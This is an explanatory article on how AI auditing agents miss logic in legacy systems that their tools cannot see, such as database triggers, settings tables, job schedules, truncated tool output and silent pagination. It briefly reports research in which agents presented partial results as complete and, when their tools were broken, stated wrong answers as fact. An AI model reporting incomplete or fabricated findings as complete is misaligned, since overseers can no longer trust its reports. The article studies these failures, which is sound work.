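# AI agents auditing systems whose logic is hidden from their inspection tools

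## Auditing agents, inspection tools and inventories

An auditing agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to examine a computer system and report on it. It might check whether a hospital's software follows a privacy rule, or draw up an inventory, which is a list meant to contain every item of some kind in a system, such as every business rule or every use of encryption.

An auditing agent can examine a system only through its inspection tools. An inspection tool is anything that shows the agent part of the system, such as a file reader, a code search, a database query or a scanner. Most systems contain more than any one of these tools returns, and the remainder can include rules that change what the system does, which are called hidden logic. Logic can be hidden without anyone intending it. For example, a discount rule stored in a database is hidden from an agent that can only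 open source files, even though the database administrator can easily see it.

Hidden logic is a particular problem in legacy systems, which are old systems still in use whose owners no longer understand the design or never documented it well. The owners are likely to want an inventory because they plan to replace the system and need to know what the replacement must do.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how an agent works, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command,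 adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, so that the model's next step can depend on the output. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which in an audit is the report.

Agents that run on Claude, Anthropic's model family, follow the same cycle. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. An audit follows a similar process, but the agent does more reading and searching instead of editing.

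The model decides when to stop. Developers can cap the number of turns or the spending, but the basic loop has no step that compares the finished work with the request. An agent fixing failing tests can make that comparison by running them, but a request to list every rule comes with no such test.

The model can use only what it learned in training and the text in the prompt, which has a maximum length. Models process text in small units called tokens, and the context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one call. Several recent Claude models have windows of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and all the output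 takes up space in the window. Bolin explains that once a Codex conversation passes a certain size, the harness compacts it by replacing the accumulated text with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Late in a long audit, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed version of files it opened earlier, unless it opens them again.

Whoever sets up the agent decides which tools it has. The standard tools in Anthropic's developer kit can read files, find them by name, search their contents and run commands. Developers can add connectors to databases and other outside services, and they can also block tools. The agent gets no message about a tool that was never connected, but if it calls a blocked one, it receives a rejection message instead of the output and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

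### Ways of examining a program

Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program, and usually keep it in a repository, a store of files with a history of changes. For many languages, a compiler translates the source code into a binary, the form that a machine runs. A company can keep running a binary long after it has lost the source code. A decompiler turns a binary back into readable source code that approximates the original.

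Static analysis examines a program without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published by the French AI company Mistral in September 2026, describes a project that used both. A European energy operator had a reservoir simulator written in 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, a language from the 1970s. It had no test suite, and the operator wanted it in C++. Mistral's engineers used static analysis to parse the code into a tree of which routine calls which. To check the translation, they inserted a line into the Fortran program that wrote out the value of a gas-density variable during a run (42.71834 in their example) and used that value to test the new C++ module.

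Static analysis covers every branch of the code, including branches that seldom run, but it requires code the analyst can read. Dynamic analysis can detect the effects of any component involved in a run, even if its code is unavailable, but only for the inputs tested. An analyst with black-box access can run a system and see its outputs but cannot inspect how it works, so dynamic analysis is the only option.

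Mistral's call tree also gives a simple example of coverage, the share of a stated set of items that someone inspected. More than a hundred agents documented the tree's routines, starting from the leaves and working upward. Coverage here is the number of documented routines divided by the total number in the tree. A coverage figure means little unless the set is stated, because "ninety percent covered" could refer to files, lines, routines or rules, and those percentages can differ widely.

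### An invented billing system

Consider a utility that sends out electricity bills. The utility, its software and all the figures about it are invented.

The billing system has six parts. A source repository holds 400 programs. The database has triggers, procedures that run automatically when certain records change. It also has a table of tariff settings, which staff can edit without changing any program. A set of jobs runs every night. A compiled tariff library calculates some of the charges, and nobody can find its source code. Finally, a fraud-scoring model that the utility bought from a vendor rates each account.

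A utility company asks an auditing agent to list every rule that can change a customer's bill. The agent's first tool reads only the source repository.

If the 400 programs average 1,000 lines each, at roughly ten tokens a line, they total about four million tokens, four times what fits in a one-million-token context window. The agent therefore lists the files, searches for the field that stores the amount due, reads the programs in batches and keeps notes. After several hundred tool calls, it writes a report with 300 rules, each with a program name and a line number. One of the rules is that the system adds a 2 percent late fee when a payment is more than 30 days overdue.

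The agent has opened all 400 programs, but it has inspected only one of the system's six parts. Nobody can calculate what share of the rules it has covered, because that requires a full list of the rules, which the utility commissioned the audit to get.

### Wrong entries and missing items

An inventory of a system's rules can include wrong entries or omit rules the system applies. Researchers who evaluate search engines measure these failures separately, as precision and recall. If L is the set of listed rules and T is the set the system applies, precision is the share of listed rules that are correct, |L ∩ T| / |L|, and recall is the share of the system's rules that are listed, |L ∩ T| / |T|. A reader can calculate precision by checking each entry, but calculating recall also requires the size of T, which the audit report does not contain.

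A reader with access to the repository can check the late fee, for example, by opening the program at the relevant line and seeing whether the code adds 2 percent after 30 days. If 300 such checks are too many, the reader can check 30 entries picked at random. Three bad entries would suggest that roughly a tenth of the list is bad.

Suppose a database trigger cancels the late fee for customers on a hardship register, but none of the 300 entries in the agent's inventory mentions it. A reader could check every entry and still not discover the trigger. The reader also can't tell from the report how many rules are missing, because the agent could have written the same report about a system with 301 rules or one with 900.

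Financial auditors work under a standard that covers this situation, *AS 2315* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. The board points out that an auditor who samples the recorded items in an account cannot detect that the account is too low because somebody left items out. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales or later cash payments for unrecorded purchases.

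The PCAOB notes that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement (the amended wording of this paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026). For example, confirming the recorded sums that customers owe cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. Similarly, the billing agent cannot rely on reading all 400 programs to reveal logic held outside them.

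For the utility, the issued bills could serve the same purpose as the shipping documents. If the 300 rules fail to reproduce the amounts on a sample of those bills, either an entry is wrong or a rule is missing. A match is weaker evidence, because a missing rule that applies to one customer in ten thousand will probably not affect any bill in the sample.

The two kinds of failure also overlap. The late-fee entry describes the program correctly but is misleading about the bill, because customers on the hardship register pay no fee. A reader who checks the entry against the cited line will still accept it. Precision figures based on checking citations are therefore likely to be somewhat too high wherever hidden logic can override the code.

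An agent can at least record the gaps it notices. *Reversa* (de Macedo and da Costa, 2026) describes a team of agents that documents a legacy system and separates confirmed claims, inferred claims and gaps that a person must resolve. On a cash-machine program in COBOL, a business language dating from around 1960, the agents produced 517 claims and registered 10 gaps. That count does not show how many gaps the agents missed. A full comparison of the old program's behavior with its replacement's might have revealed more, but de Macedo and da Costa had not completed one.

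### Agents at work on old systems

Governments and companies already give agents this kind of work. In July 2026 the Canadian province of Alberta announced that agents using Claude models had reviewed more than 466 million lines of government code in about 20 hours. *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* (Government of Alberta, 2026) describes the result as the province's "first complete picture of the health and security of its systems". The ministry responsible runs more than 1,280 applications and 3,400 code repositories for all 27 provincial ministries.

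Anthropic's customer story *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a review that used the company's own models. About 50 agents worked in parallel, looking for security weaknesses and gaps in documentation. In each repository, a rules engine first flagged known patterns. The agents then reviewed the flags and cited the exact file and line for each finding so that developers could verify it. Alberta's team estimates that the same review could otherwise have taken around six and a half years.

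The citations address wrong entries, or at least make them easy to find. As for missing entries, Anthropic reports that the scan covered every repository Alberta owns, which is a clear and checkable boundary. Neither account gives a coverage figure for anything outside the repositories, such as live database settings or components that exist only as binaries. That scope may be sensible for a security review of source code.

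Missing hidden logic is riskier when an agent inventories old software for replacement than when it scans for security flaws. One Alberta ministry has 185 aging applications, and the province plans to have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyze what they do and consolidate them into 16 modern ones. A security flaw that a scan misses stays where it was, but if the inventory misses a rule about who gets a benefit, the new application may lack that rule. The error could then go unnoticed until someone gets the wrong payment.

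Mistral's project was far smaller than Alberta's, but its agents still needed more than the 40,000 lines of Fortran. Some of the documentation was in old PDFs, which the engineers gave the agents along with the code. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) treats this as normal for old codebases, where the repository no longer fully describes how the system behaves. Some of what a newcomer has to learn is outside the repository, in legacy services, workarounds and what other teams have come to depend on.

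## Where a system keeps logic that code-reading tools miss

An agent reads source code by following calls. In the invented billing system, the program that prepares a bill calls a routine that works out the amount due, which calls another that adds the late fee. The agent cannot follow a call when the code does not show what is being called. It also misses any rule that the utility keeps outside the code.

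### Call graphs and soundiness

A call graph is a map of these links. Each routine is a node, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from it to each routine it may call. The call tree that Mistral's engineers extracted from the Fortran simulator was a call graph. Developers also give call graphs to language models as context about a program, according to *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026). An agent that has only a text search builds a rough version by searching for a routine's name and opening the files that mention it.

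No tool can build an exact call graph for every program, because such a tool could also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. To test a program P that never calls a routine named `discount`, one would write a second program that runs P and then calls `discount`. The exact call graph of the second program would have an edge to `discount` if P eventually finishes, and no such edge if P runs forever.

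Real tools only approximate a sound analysis, which is one whose result covers everything the program could do in any run. A tool can get close by including every call that looks possible, but this produces a huge call graph. In *Total Recall?*, Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) tested several tools on Batik, a Java graphics toolkit. With a permissive method, a tool called OPAL found 93 percent of the calls that occurred in recorded runs, but its graph had 5 million edges, fewer than 1 percent of which occurred in those runs. A more selective method cut the graph to about 129,000 edges but found only 58 percent of the recorded calls.

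*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "soundy" for an analysis that covers all possible behavior of most language features but deliberately leaves out a few that experts know are hard to analyze. For example, a JavaScript tool may treat `eval`, which runs text as code, as if it did nothing. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program tool that avoided such omissions. They accepted the omissions, since a tool can be useful without being sound, but objected that researchers mention them only in passing, which leads outsiders to think the analysis is complete. An auditing agent is in the same position as those outsiders when a tool gives it only a list of edges.

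### Calls whose target is chosen at run time

In COBOL, one program starts another with a CALL statement, which can name its target or take the name from a variable:

```
CALL 'LATEFEE' USING BILL-REC.

MOVE CUST-FEE-PGM TO WS-PGM.
CALL WS-PGM USING BILL-REC.
```

The last line is a dynamic CALL, which starts whichever program the variable `WS-PGM` names at that moment. Here the name comes from a field in the customer's record, so a search for `LATEFEE` finds the first CALL and misses the last one, even if most customer records contain that name.

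*Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) describes a system of agents that documents COBOL projects. It builds a graph of files from the keywords CALL and LINK, and puts files that no other file calls at the top level. If other programs call a fee program only through a variable that holds its name, a graph that cannot resolve the variable has no edge leading to the fee program. The fee program would then appear at the top level, as if no other program called it.

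Java programs can do something similar through reflection, which lets a program look up a class (a unit of code) by name while it runs:

```
String name = settings.get("fee.class");
Object fee = Class.forName(name).newInstance();
```

When a class name is in a settings file, the source code shows that the program creates an object but not which class it belongs to. Rafieian and colleagues give a small example in which the name is in a variable just one line away. Even then, OPAL omits the resulting call because it resolves a name only when the name is a constant, and it prints no warning.

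A single lookup of a class by name can hide a whole program from code-reading tools. Helm and colleagues analyzed Xerces, an XML library, starting from a few lines that select the parser through a class name in a system property. Four of the eight combinations of tool and method they tried produced an empty graph for the library's core code.

Database commands that a program assembles from strings cause the same trouble:

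```
sql = "UPDATE " + table + " SET amount_due = 0 WHERE " + condition
db.execute(sql)
```

The source contains no complete command, so an agent that searches for programs that update the `bills` table will not find this line. The condition, which is the business rule, may be in a database row. A careful tool can at least mark where this happens. *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that does this for SAS, a statistics language in which programs can build the name of a macro (a reusable block of code) while they run. The scanner flags each such name for a person to review.

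### Measured recall of call graphs

Researchers measure how much a call graph misses by running the program, recording the calls that occur and checking whether the graph contains them. Recall is the share of recorded calls, or of recorded routines, that the graph contains. A recorded call that the graph lacks is a definite miss, but this method doesn't count calls that the chosen inputs never trigger.

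Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, measured a median recall of 0.884 on a set of real Java programs. With the best available support for features such as reflection, the median rose to 0.935, but the analysis became much slower. Objects that programs create or access through native code (compiled code outside Java) and calls that the Java runtime starts by itself caused more of the misses than reflective calls did.

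Causes differ between languages. A JavaScript program can compute the name of the function it calls. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) found in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* that these computed names were the largest cause of low recall, at 70 percent.

Many newer figures are lower than 0.884, although the studies count different things. On four Java programs, Helm and colleagues found that the selective method recalled 30 to 91 percent of calls, depending on the tool and the program. The graph that reached 91 percent was also the least precise, and a run confirmed under 3 percent of its edges. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps and found that they missed 61 percent of the executed methods on average. The test runs used random taps and reached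 only about 8 percent of each app's methods, so the tools could well have missed more than the study could count.

In *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, Islam and Guan (November 2026) examined methods that obtain sensitive data or could disclose it. Across the 261 apps that all five of their tools could process, the median share of recorded sensitive methods included in the call graph was 95.6 percent for Gator and 36.8 percent for FlowDroid, a widely used privacy analyzer. However, Gator produced graphs for only 733 of the 1,055 apps in the full collection, mostly because it ran out of memory on the others.

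*When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) is the study closest to an audit, because it tests the conclusion a reader would draw from a graph, that a function with no path leading to it can never run. In asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions, the graph marked 123 of 134 functions as unreachable. The project's own test script ran 86 of those, and extra runs designed by the researchers brought the total to 113. In a second program, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. A security scanner had flagged five places in asciinema functions that the graph marked as unreachable, and all five functions ran.

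These two programs are not typical. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski picked them because the automatic graph differed from one drawn by hand. They also cite an earlier study of 39 Python projects in which another tool, PyCG, found 49 percent of the observed calls. That figure is probably a better guide to Python in general.

A few missing edges in a call graph can hide much of a program. Asciinema stores the class for each user command in a variable, `cmd`, and later runs whatever `args.cmd(...)` refers to. Restoring three edges of that kind, plus one for a function that another function receives as a default value, made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. An agent that treats code with no visible caller as dead could therefore leave a large block of live rules out of an inventory because of one line it could not follow.

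Code-reading tools can be made to warn users about at least some of the calls they miss. Rafieian and colleagues used an agent to trace missed calls to the responsible lines in three Java tools, and inserted warnings there. They estimate that the warnings would flag 74 to 92 percent of the missed calls in programs outside the training set, depending on the tool.

### Triggers and stored procedures

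The billing database's hardship rule could look like this:

```
CREATE TRIGGER waive_late_fee BEFORE INSERT ON charges
FOR EACH ROW
  IF NEW.kind = 'LATE' AND EXISTS
     (SELECT 1 FROM hardship
      WHERE customer_id = NEW.customer_id)
  THEN SET NEW.amount = 0;
  END IF;
```

When any program adds a late fee to the `charges` table, a database trigger checks whether the customer is on the hardship register and, if so, sets the fee to zero. The program's code contains an ordinary INSERT command with the full amount and doesn't mention the trigger, so a code-reading tool won't find even an unresolved call to it.

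A database stores the text of a trigger in its own catalog. The repository may also hold the script that created the trigger, and an agent would find that script by searching for `CREATE TRIGGER`. But a database administrator can change or delete the trigger in the live database without editing the script, so the script is only evidence of what the trigger once did.

A stored procedure is easier to notice because the program calls it by name, as in `CALL apply_adjustments(:bill_id)`. The database keeps the routine itself, so someone reading the source code can see that something adjusts the bill and which procedure to ask for, but not what the adjustment is.

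*A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) describes moving such code from Oracle's database to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. It treats the links between database objects, and the order in which those objects run, as a central difficulty alongside translating between the two dialects. A language model helps recover some of the links and writes the new code, while conventional software builds the dependency graph and checks that the process has covered all the source. That check misses any object that was not exported from the database.

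Code inside a single program can also run without a visible call. In an Android example from Samhi and colleagues, an app calls `execute()` on a background task, and Android's framework then runs `doInBackground()`, which the app's own code never calls. In Python, reading a value that looks like stored data can run a function, and the asciinema graph missed 13 calls of this type.

### Settings tables

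A settings table holds values that programs look up while they run. Part of the utility's table might read:

```
setting             value   last_changed
MIN_BILL_AMOUNT     5.00    2019-03-01
ROUNDING_MODE       DOWN    2011-07-15
FEE_EXEMPT_CLASS    M       2022-11-30
```

The matching line of code could be `if cust_class == setting("FEE_EXEMPT_CLASS"): fee = 0`. From that line alone, an agent can tell that the program can exempt one class of customer from the late fee, but not which class or whether the rule is active, because an empty value would switch it off. In a good inventory entry, the agent would state both unknowns and name the setting, rather than copy a default value or an old comment from the code.

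Some programs treat each row of a table as a rule. A loop might read every row of a discount table, compare its condition with the customer's record and, if they match, subtract the amount in the last column. The same loop works whether the table holds 5 discounts or 500, so an agent could describe the loop accurately without listing any of the discounts.

### Job schedules

Many old systems do most of their work at night, when a scheduler starts programs at fixed times. These two lines are in the format of cron, the standard scheduler on Unix systems:

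```
15 2 * * *   billing   /opt/billing/run BILLCALC
30 4 1 * *   billing   /opt/billing/run ADJUST --cap=40
```

The first line runs the bill calculation at 2:15 every night. The second runs a program called ADJUST at 4:30 on the first day of each month and passes it the number 40, which in this invented case is the maximum percentage a bill may rise in a month. The source of ADJUST shows that a cap exists, but only the schedule shows that the cap is 40 percent, that ADJUST runs monthly, and that it starts after that night's bill calculation.

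No program in the repository calls ADJUST, so a call graph shows it without incoming edges. *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* labels such macros "orphans", which may be dead code or entry points that a separate driver program starts. The graph looks the same in both cases, so an agent needs the schedule or a log of past runs to tell them apart.

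Code-reading tools can just as easily miss schedules inside an app. The Android malware Scylla registers its harmful code with the phone's job scheduler, which starts it only under certain conditions. Samhi and colleagues found that 4 of their 13 tools could reach the point where that code starts.

### Form-level conditions

Business programs from the 1990s often put rules in the screens themselves. In Visual Basic 6, a Microsoft language from 1998, a programmer attaches code to events such as a clerk leaving a field:

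```
Private Sub txtReading_LostFocus()
    cmdSave.Enabled = _
        (Val(txtReading.Text) >= Val(lblPrevious.Caption))
End Sub
```

The screen where clerks enter meter readings disables the Save button if a new reading is lower than the previous one. The routine that stores the reading has no such check, because none was needed while clerks used this screen.

The code is in a form file in the repository, so a file reader can open it. An agent can still miss the code by going straight to the class that stores readings and stopping when it finds a routine that looks complete. The code also looks like screen behavior, so someone who replaces the desktop screen with a web page might drop it along with the old buttons and labels. Readings from a new mobile app would then skip the check.

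### Generated code and programs without source

Sometimes the repository holds the ingredients of a program and not the program. A build process might turn a spreadsheet of prices into C code:

```
tariffs.csv:   RES,0,500,0.142
build step:    gen_tariff tariffs.csv > tariff.c
```

A spreadsheet row sets a price of 14.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 500 units a household uses. A generator turns the spreadsheet into `tariff.c`, which exists only on the machine that builds the system, so an agent that searches the C files for price bands finds nothing. Reading the spreadsheet only partly solves the problem, because the generator may add rules, such as rounding or a default price for a missing band. If somebody once saved a copy of `tariff.c` in the repository, the agent may find that copy and cite prices that are years out of date.

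For the utility's compiled tariff library, even the ingredients are missing. All that the source reader sees is the call:

```
CALL 'TARIFLIB' USING USAGE-KWH, BAND-CODE, CHARGE.
```

The agent can report that the compiled library takes a usage figure and a band code and returns a charge. A decompiler may recover more, unless someone has deliberately obscured the binary. The vendor's fraud-scoring model leaves a similar gap, but it contains no written rules to recover. Livshits and colleagues list compiled code among the things that published analyses ignore without saying so, which in practice means treating the library as if it did nothing of interest.

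### A Visual Basic 6 migration

Most of the measurements above concern call-graph tools. The most detailed evidence on rules dropped by agents comes from a migration. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, describe the general problem, in which teams treat modernization as translation from one language to another, lose implicit rules in the process, and find out when something fails in production. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, counted the lost rules in a real system.

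The system manages shopping malls. It is written in Visual Basic 6, has been in use for more than 20 years and serves over 200 clients. The researchers chose 12 features from two of its modules, one that measures each store's water and energy use and one that handles purchasing. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, had to rewrite each feature in C#, a current Microsoft language.

Before the migration, the engineer who maintains the system read the old source code of the 12 features and catalogued 331 items. Of these, 160 were rules, such as validations and calculations, and 171 were database operations. The agent then received one folder per feature, containing the old code, a template for the new code and written instructions. It could reread files and revise its own work, but nobody gave it feedback.

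Afterwards the engineer checked each item. A rule counted as equivalent if the new version behaved exactly like the old one. For the database operations, the engineer ran both versions through the same scenario and compared the stored records.

| Complexity of feature | Features | Catalogued items | Database operations preserved | Rules preserved | Overall | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
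| Low | 6 | 75 | 100% | 83% | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 126 | 77% | 85% | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 130 | 51% | 42% | 47% | $10.23 |
| All | 12 | 331 | 71% | 69% | 70% | $4.19 |

The overall figure of 70 percent pools all 331 items, and the two complex features lower it because they contain 130 of those items. The average across features is 80 percent. Together, the 12 migrations took 59 minutes and cost about $50.

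The agent left out 94 of the 100 items it failed on. Alves and colleagues classed the other six as bad implementations, such as a check that tests the wrong condition. Of the omitted items, 42 belonged to neighboring functions such as batch imports, reports and e-mail notifications. Another 22 were single database operations, 20 were single rules, and 10 were connections to other modules.

How well the agent preserved rules depended more on where the old programmers had put them than on the size of the feature. The feature for negotiating proposals has 4,158 lines, and the agent preserved 92 percent of its rules, which are mostly together in well-organized classes. The feature for managing brands has only 926 lines, but the agent preserved just 67 percent of its rules. For example, it dropped the filter `IdMarca > 0`, which keeps out invalid records in the form that loads the list of brands.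 It also dropped validation rules in form events from the feature for mobile devices.

Alves and colleagues conclude that the agent kept explicit rules and overlooked implicit ones. Their clearest case is the feature for types of consumption, such as water and energy. The old system blocks the deletion of certain types. Some of the protected codes are system defaults, and another comes from a global variable, `cfg_codigotr`, which the program loads from the database at startup. The agent left out this restriction and an optional parameter, `NaoEnergia` ("not energy"), that removes energy from the results when switched on.

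Such an omission can let purchases go ahead without the approval that a client's settings require. If a client has turned on approval levels, the old system e-mails the approvers when someone saves a purchase request and holds the request until they respond. The new version saves every request as open and e-mails nobody.

Most of the missed items were in files that the agent had. A file reader would have returned them, so they were not hidden logic as defined here. The agent either did not notice them or decided that they were outside its task, and the study's results cannot show which. For an audit, this is more worrying in one respect, because an agent with access to every form and settings table may still not report the rules in them. But an agent that must list rules might mention an e-mail step that an agent writing new code would skip.

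The numbers come from one agent and one model, working on one company's system in April 2026. The agent had a single pass at each feature, and Alves and colleagues expect repeated rounds with feedback to do better. The 47 percent figure is based on only two complex features, so it could easily have come out differently.

The completeness of the catalog is less certain than the grading. One engineer compiled the catalog, supervised the migrations and graded the results. A second engineer independently graded the 160 rules and agreed with the first on 149, which supports the grading. But the second engineer worked from the same catalog, so the check could not reveal rules missing from it.

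The engineer also compiled the catalog by reading source code, so it would not include a rule that exists only in a database trigger or a job schedule. The new C# version used the same database as the old one, so any triggers there would have kept working even if neither the agent nor the engineer knew about them.

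## How an agent's own tools narrow what it sees

An inspection tool can have access to a rule and still not show it to the agent. It may return only part of a long list, skip a file, or run after the evidence is gone. If an error message or note flags the omission, the agent can react. Otherwise, the agent gets an incomplete result that looks normal.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns a result that is not good enough for the task, without adequate warning to the agent or user. In one example, a service holding 10,000 records returns the first 1,000, and the agent reports them as "the records". The researchers tested an agent on 15 biology resources and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in a resource's interface for other programs and 25 in the wrapper, the code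 that connects this interface to the agent. The agent generally told the user when a service was down or refused access, but often failed to mention that results might be cut short. The 91 cases do not give a failure rate, because the researchers tested places where they already suspected a problem.

Agents often accept what a tool gives them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools, and 6 to 26 percent of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact.

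### A query that returns exactly 100 rows

Suppose the utility's scheduler holds 137 jobs, and the agent's tool returns at most 100 rows per call, sorted by name:

```
list_jobs()            100 rows, ACCTSYNC to RATELOAD
list_jobs(offset=100)   37 rows, READCHK to WRITEOFF
```

The agent makes only the first call, counts the rows and reports that the system runs 100 scheduled jobs. All 100 entries are correct, so a reader who checks them will find nothing wrong. But the system has 137 jobs, so recall is only 73 percent. One of the missing jobs, WRITEOFF, cancels small unpaid balances and so changes bills.

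The second call would have shown whether the scheduler held only 100 jobs, since in that case it would have returned no rows. But nothing in the first result indicates that the agent needs to make that call. The tool could have included the total of 137 or a note that more rows exist.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such signals matter. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match. The agent should ask which one the user means before canceling. The table gives the share of runs in which agents acted without asking.

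| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| First match, no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| First match, limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| First match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| First match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, opened the second record whenever a count revealed it. Most of the earlier agents did so in fewer than half of their runs. When nothing indicated a second record, the newest models acted about as often as when only one existed.

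Better reasoning cannot close that last gap. Let P₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and P₂ the probability when two do. Zhao and colleagues prove that |P₁ − P₂| ≤ d, where d, the total-variation distance, is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any event the agent can observe. If every permitted lookup returns the same thing in both cases, d is zero, so the agent must act before asking equally often in both. Likewise, if the scheduler tool had no second page, an agent would report "100 jobs" just as often when there were 137 jobs as when there were 100.

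Agents may not request a second page even when one exists. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from a program that passes data from project trackers and similar services to coding agents. They found no case of an agent requesting a second page after an oversized response. This did not hold in two other collections of logs, so it is not true of agents in general.

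A request for the next page can also fail silently. If the marker for that page is invalid or expired and the server returns the first page again, the agent could mistake a partial list for a complete one. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed set of protocols for connecting agents, advises servers to return a clear error in such cases.

### Output cut at a length limit

The harness can shorten a result after the tool has produced it. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) found this in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from recordings of a Linux system's activity. Their harness kept each result up to a fixed number of characters and discarded the rest. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results.

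The results were in JSON, a text format with named fields, and the fields always came in the same order, so the cut removed the same ones each time. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3 percent of calls and another in only 4.7 percent. The context window had room for both, since the largest prompt filled less than 6 percent of it.

The cut damages long listings most, which is a problem for anyone compiling an inventory. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed recorded results, it damaged half of the process listings but only 1 percent of the short summaries. In a recording from a real deployment, it removed all 128 records in the later list.

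The cut's effect on the agent's answers is less clear. The agent did much worse on faults whose evidence was in the later list, but the researchers do not attribute the whole difference to the cut. In a controlled test with the cut restored, the agent needed 28 percent more tool calls but still named the culprit in all 15 runs, because the culprit also appeared in other results. An inventory has less of this redundancy, since a rule may appear only once, at the end of one listing.

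A careful agent might notice that a JSON result was cut off partway because the JSON is malformed, but a plain message about the cut works better. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) searched 56,164 tool outputs from coding agents and found 518 with a marker that announced a cut. When the marker included advice, such as narrowing the search, agents narrowed their next request 76.9 percent of the time. With a bare marker, they did so 44.0 percent of the time, based on only 50 cases. The study did not establish whether the agents recovered the right text.

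Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven software kits for building agents. Two had general-purpose truncation functions that ignored the structure of the data. One kept only the first 500 characters, and the other deleted the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. They found only one truncation function that removed whole lines and reported doing so.

When a tool shortens its output without indicating it, the omission is also hard to discover afterwards. The log of a run normally records what the model received, so anyone reviewing it sees the same shortened output.

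### Searches that miss and files that tools skip

A text search returns only text that matches the query. In a billing system, one program might call the late fee `late_fee`, another `LT-CHG` and a third `penalty`. An agent that searches for `late_fee` gets correct matches and no warning that it missed the other two names, because the search worked as intended.

Petrova and colleagues simulated this kind of search on 500 real issues from Python projects, using words from each issue. In 221 cases, or 44 percent, the search missed the file that the developers eventually changed. One missed file was `conf/global_settings.py`, whose path shared no part of a word with the issue. The simulation kept at most 50 files per issue, which could explain some of the misses. A real agent can also try other words after a poor result.

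Ignore rules also hide files from an agent without warning. A `.gitignore` file lists files that Git, the standard version-control program, should leave out of a repository, often generated code and settings for one machine. An agent working from a copy of the repository never receives those files. Even on the original machine, some search tools, including the widely used ripgrep, skip them by default. If an ignored file on the utility's production server raises the late fee from 2 to 3 percent, the agent will report 2 percent.

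Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, estimate that 20 percent of projects with settings or instruction files for coding agents use `.gitignore` to keep all of those files out of the repository. An inventory of agent use based on those files would miss these projects.

### Missing permissions

An agent that is denied access to a file usually gets an error such as "permission denied", so it can list the file as unread in its report.

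Some systems leave out items an account lacks permission to see instead of refusing the request. In the MySQL database, an account can list a table's triggers only if it has the TRIGGER privilege for that table. A cautious administrator might give the auditing agent a read-only account without that privilege. When the agent asks for the triggers on `charges`, it gets an empty list and no error, and it may conclude that no trigger changes the late fee even though the hardship rule is still active.

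### Summaries from subagents

A lead agent can divide a large system among subagents, each with its own context window. *Context Cartography* (2026) points out that the subagents return condensed results rather than everything they explored. A subagent that has read 40 billing programs might report "standard late fee with the usual exceptions", and the lead agent can't tell from that report what the exceptions are.

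A subagent may also return nothing. In a separate set of runs, Sehgal and colleagues found that 98 of 554 subagents passed nothing on, which the harness treated the same way as a report of no findings. About half of the 554 had stopped exactly at their step limit. To the parent agent, a subagent that ran out of steps can therefore look like one that finished and found no problems.

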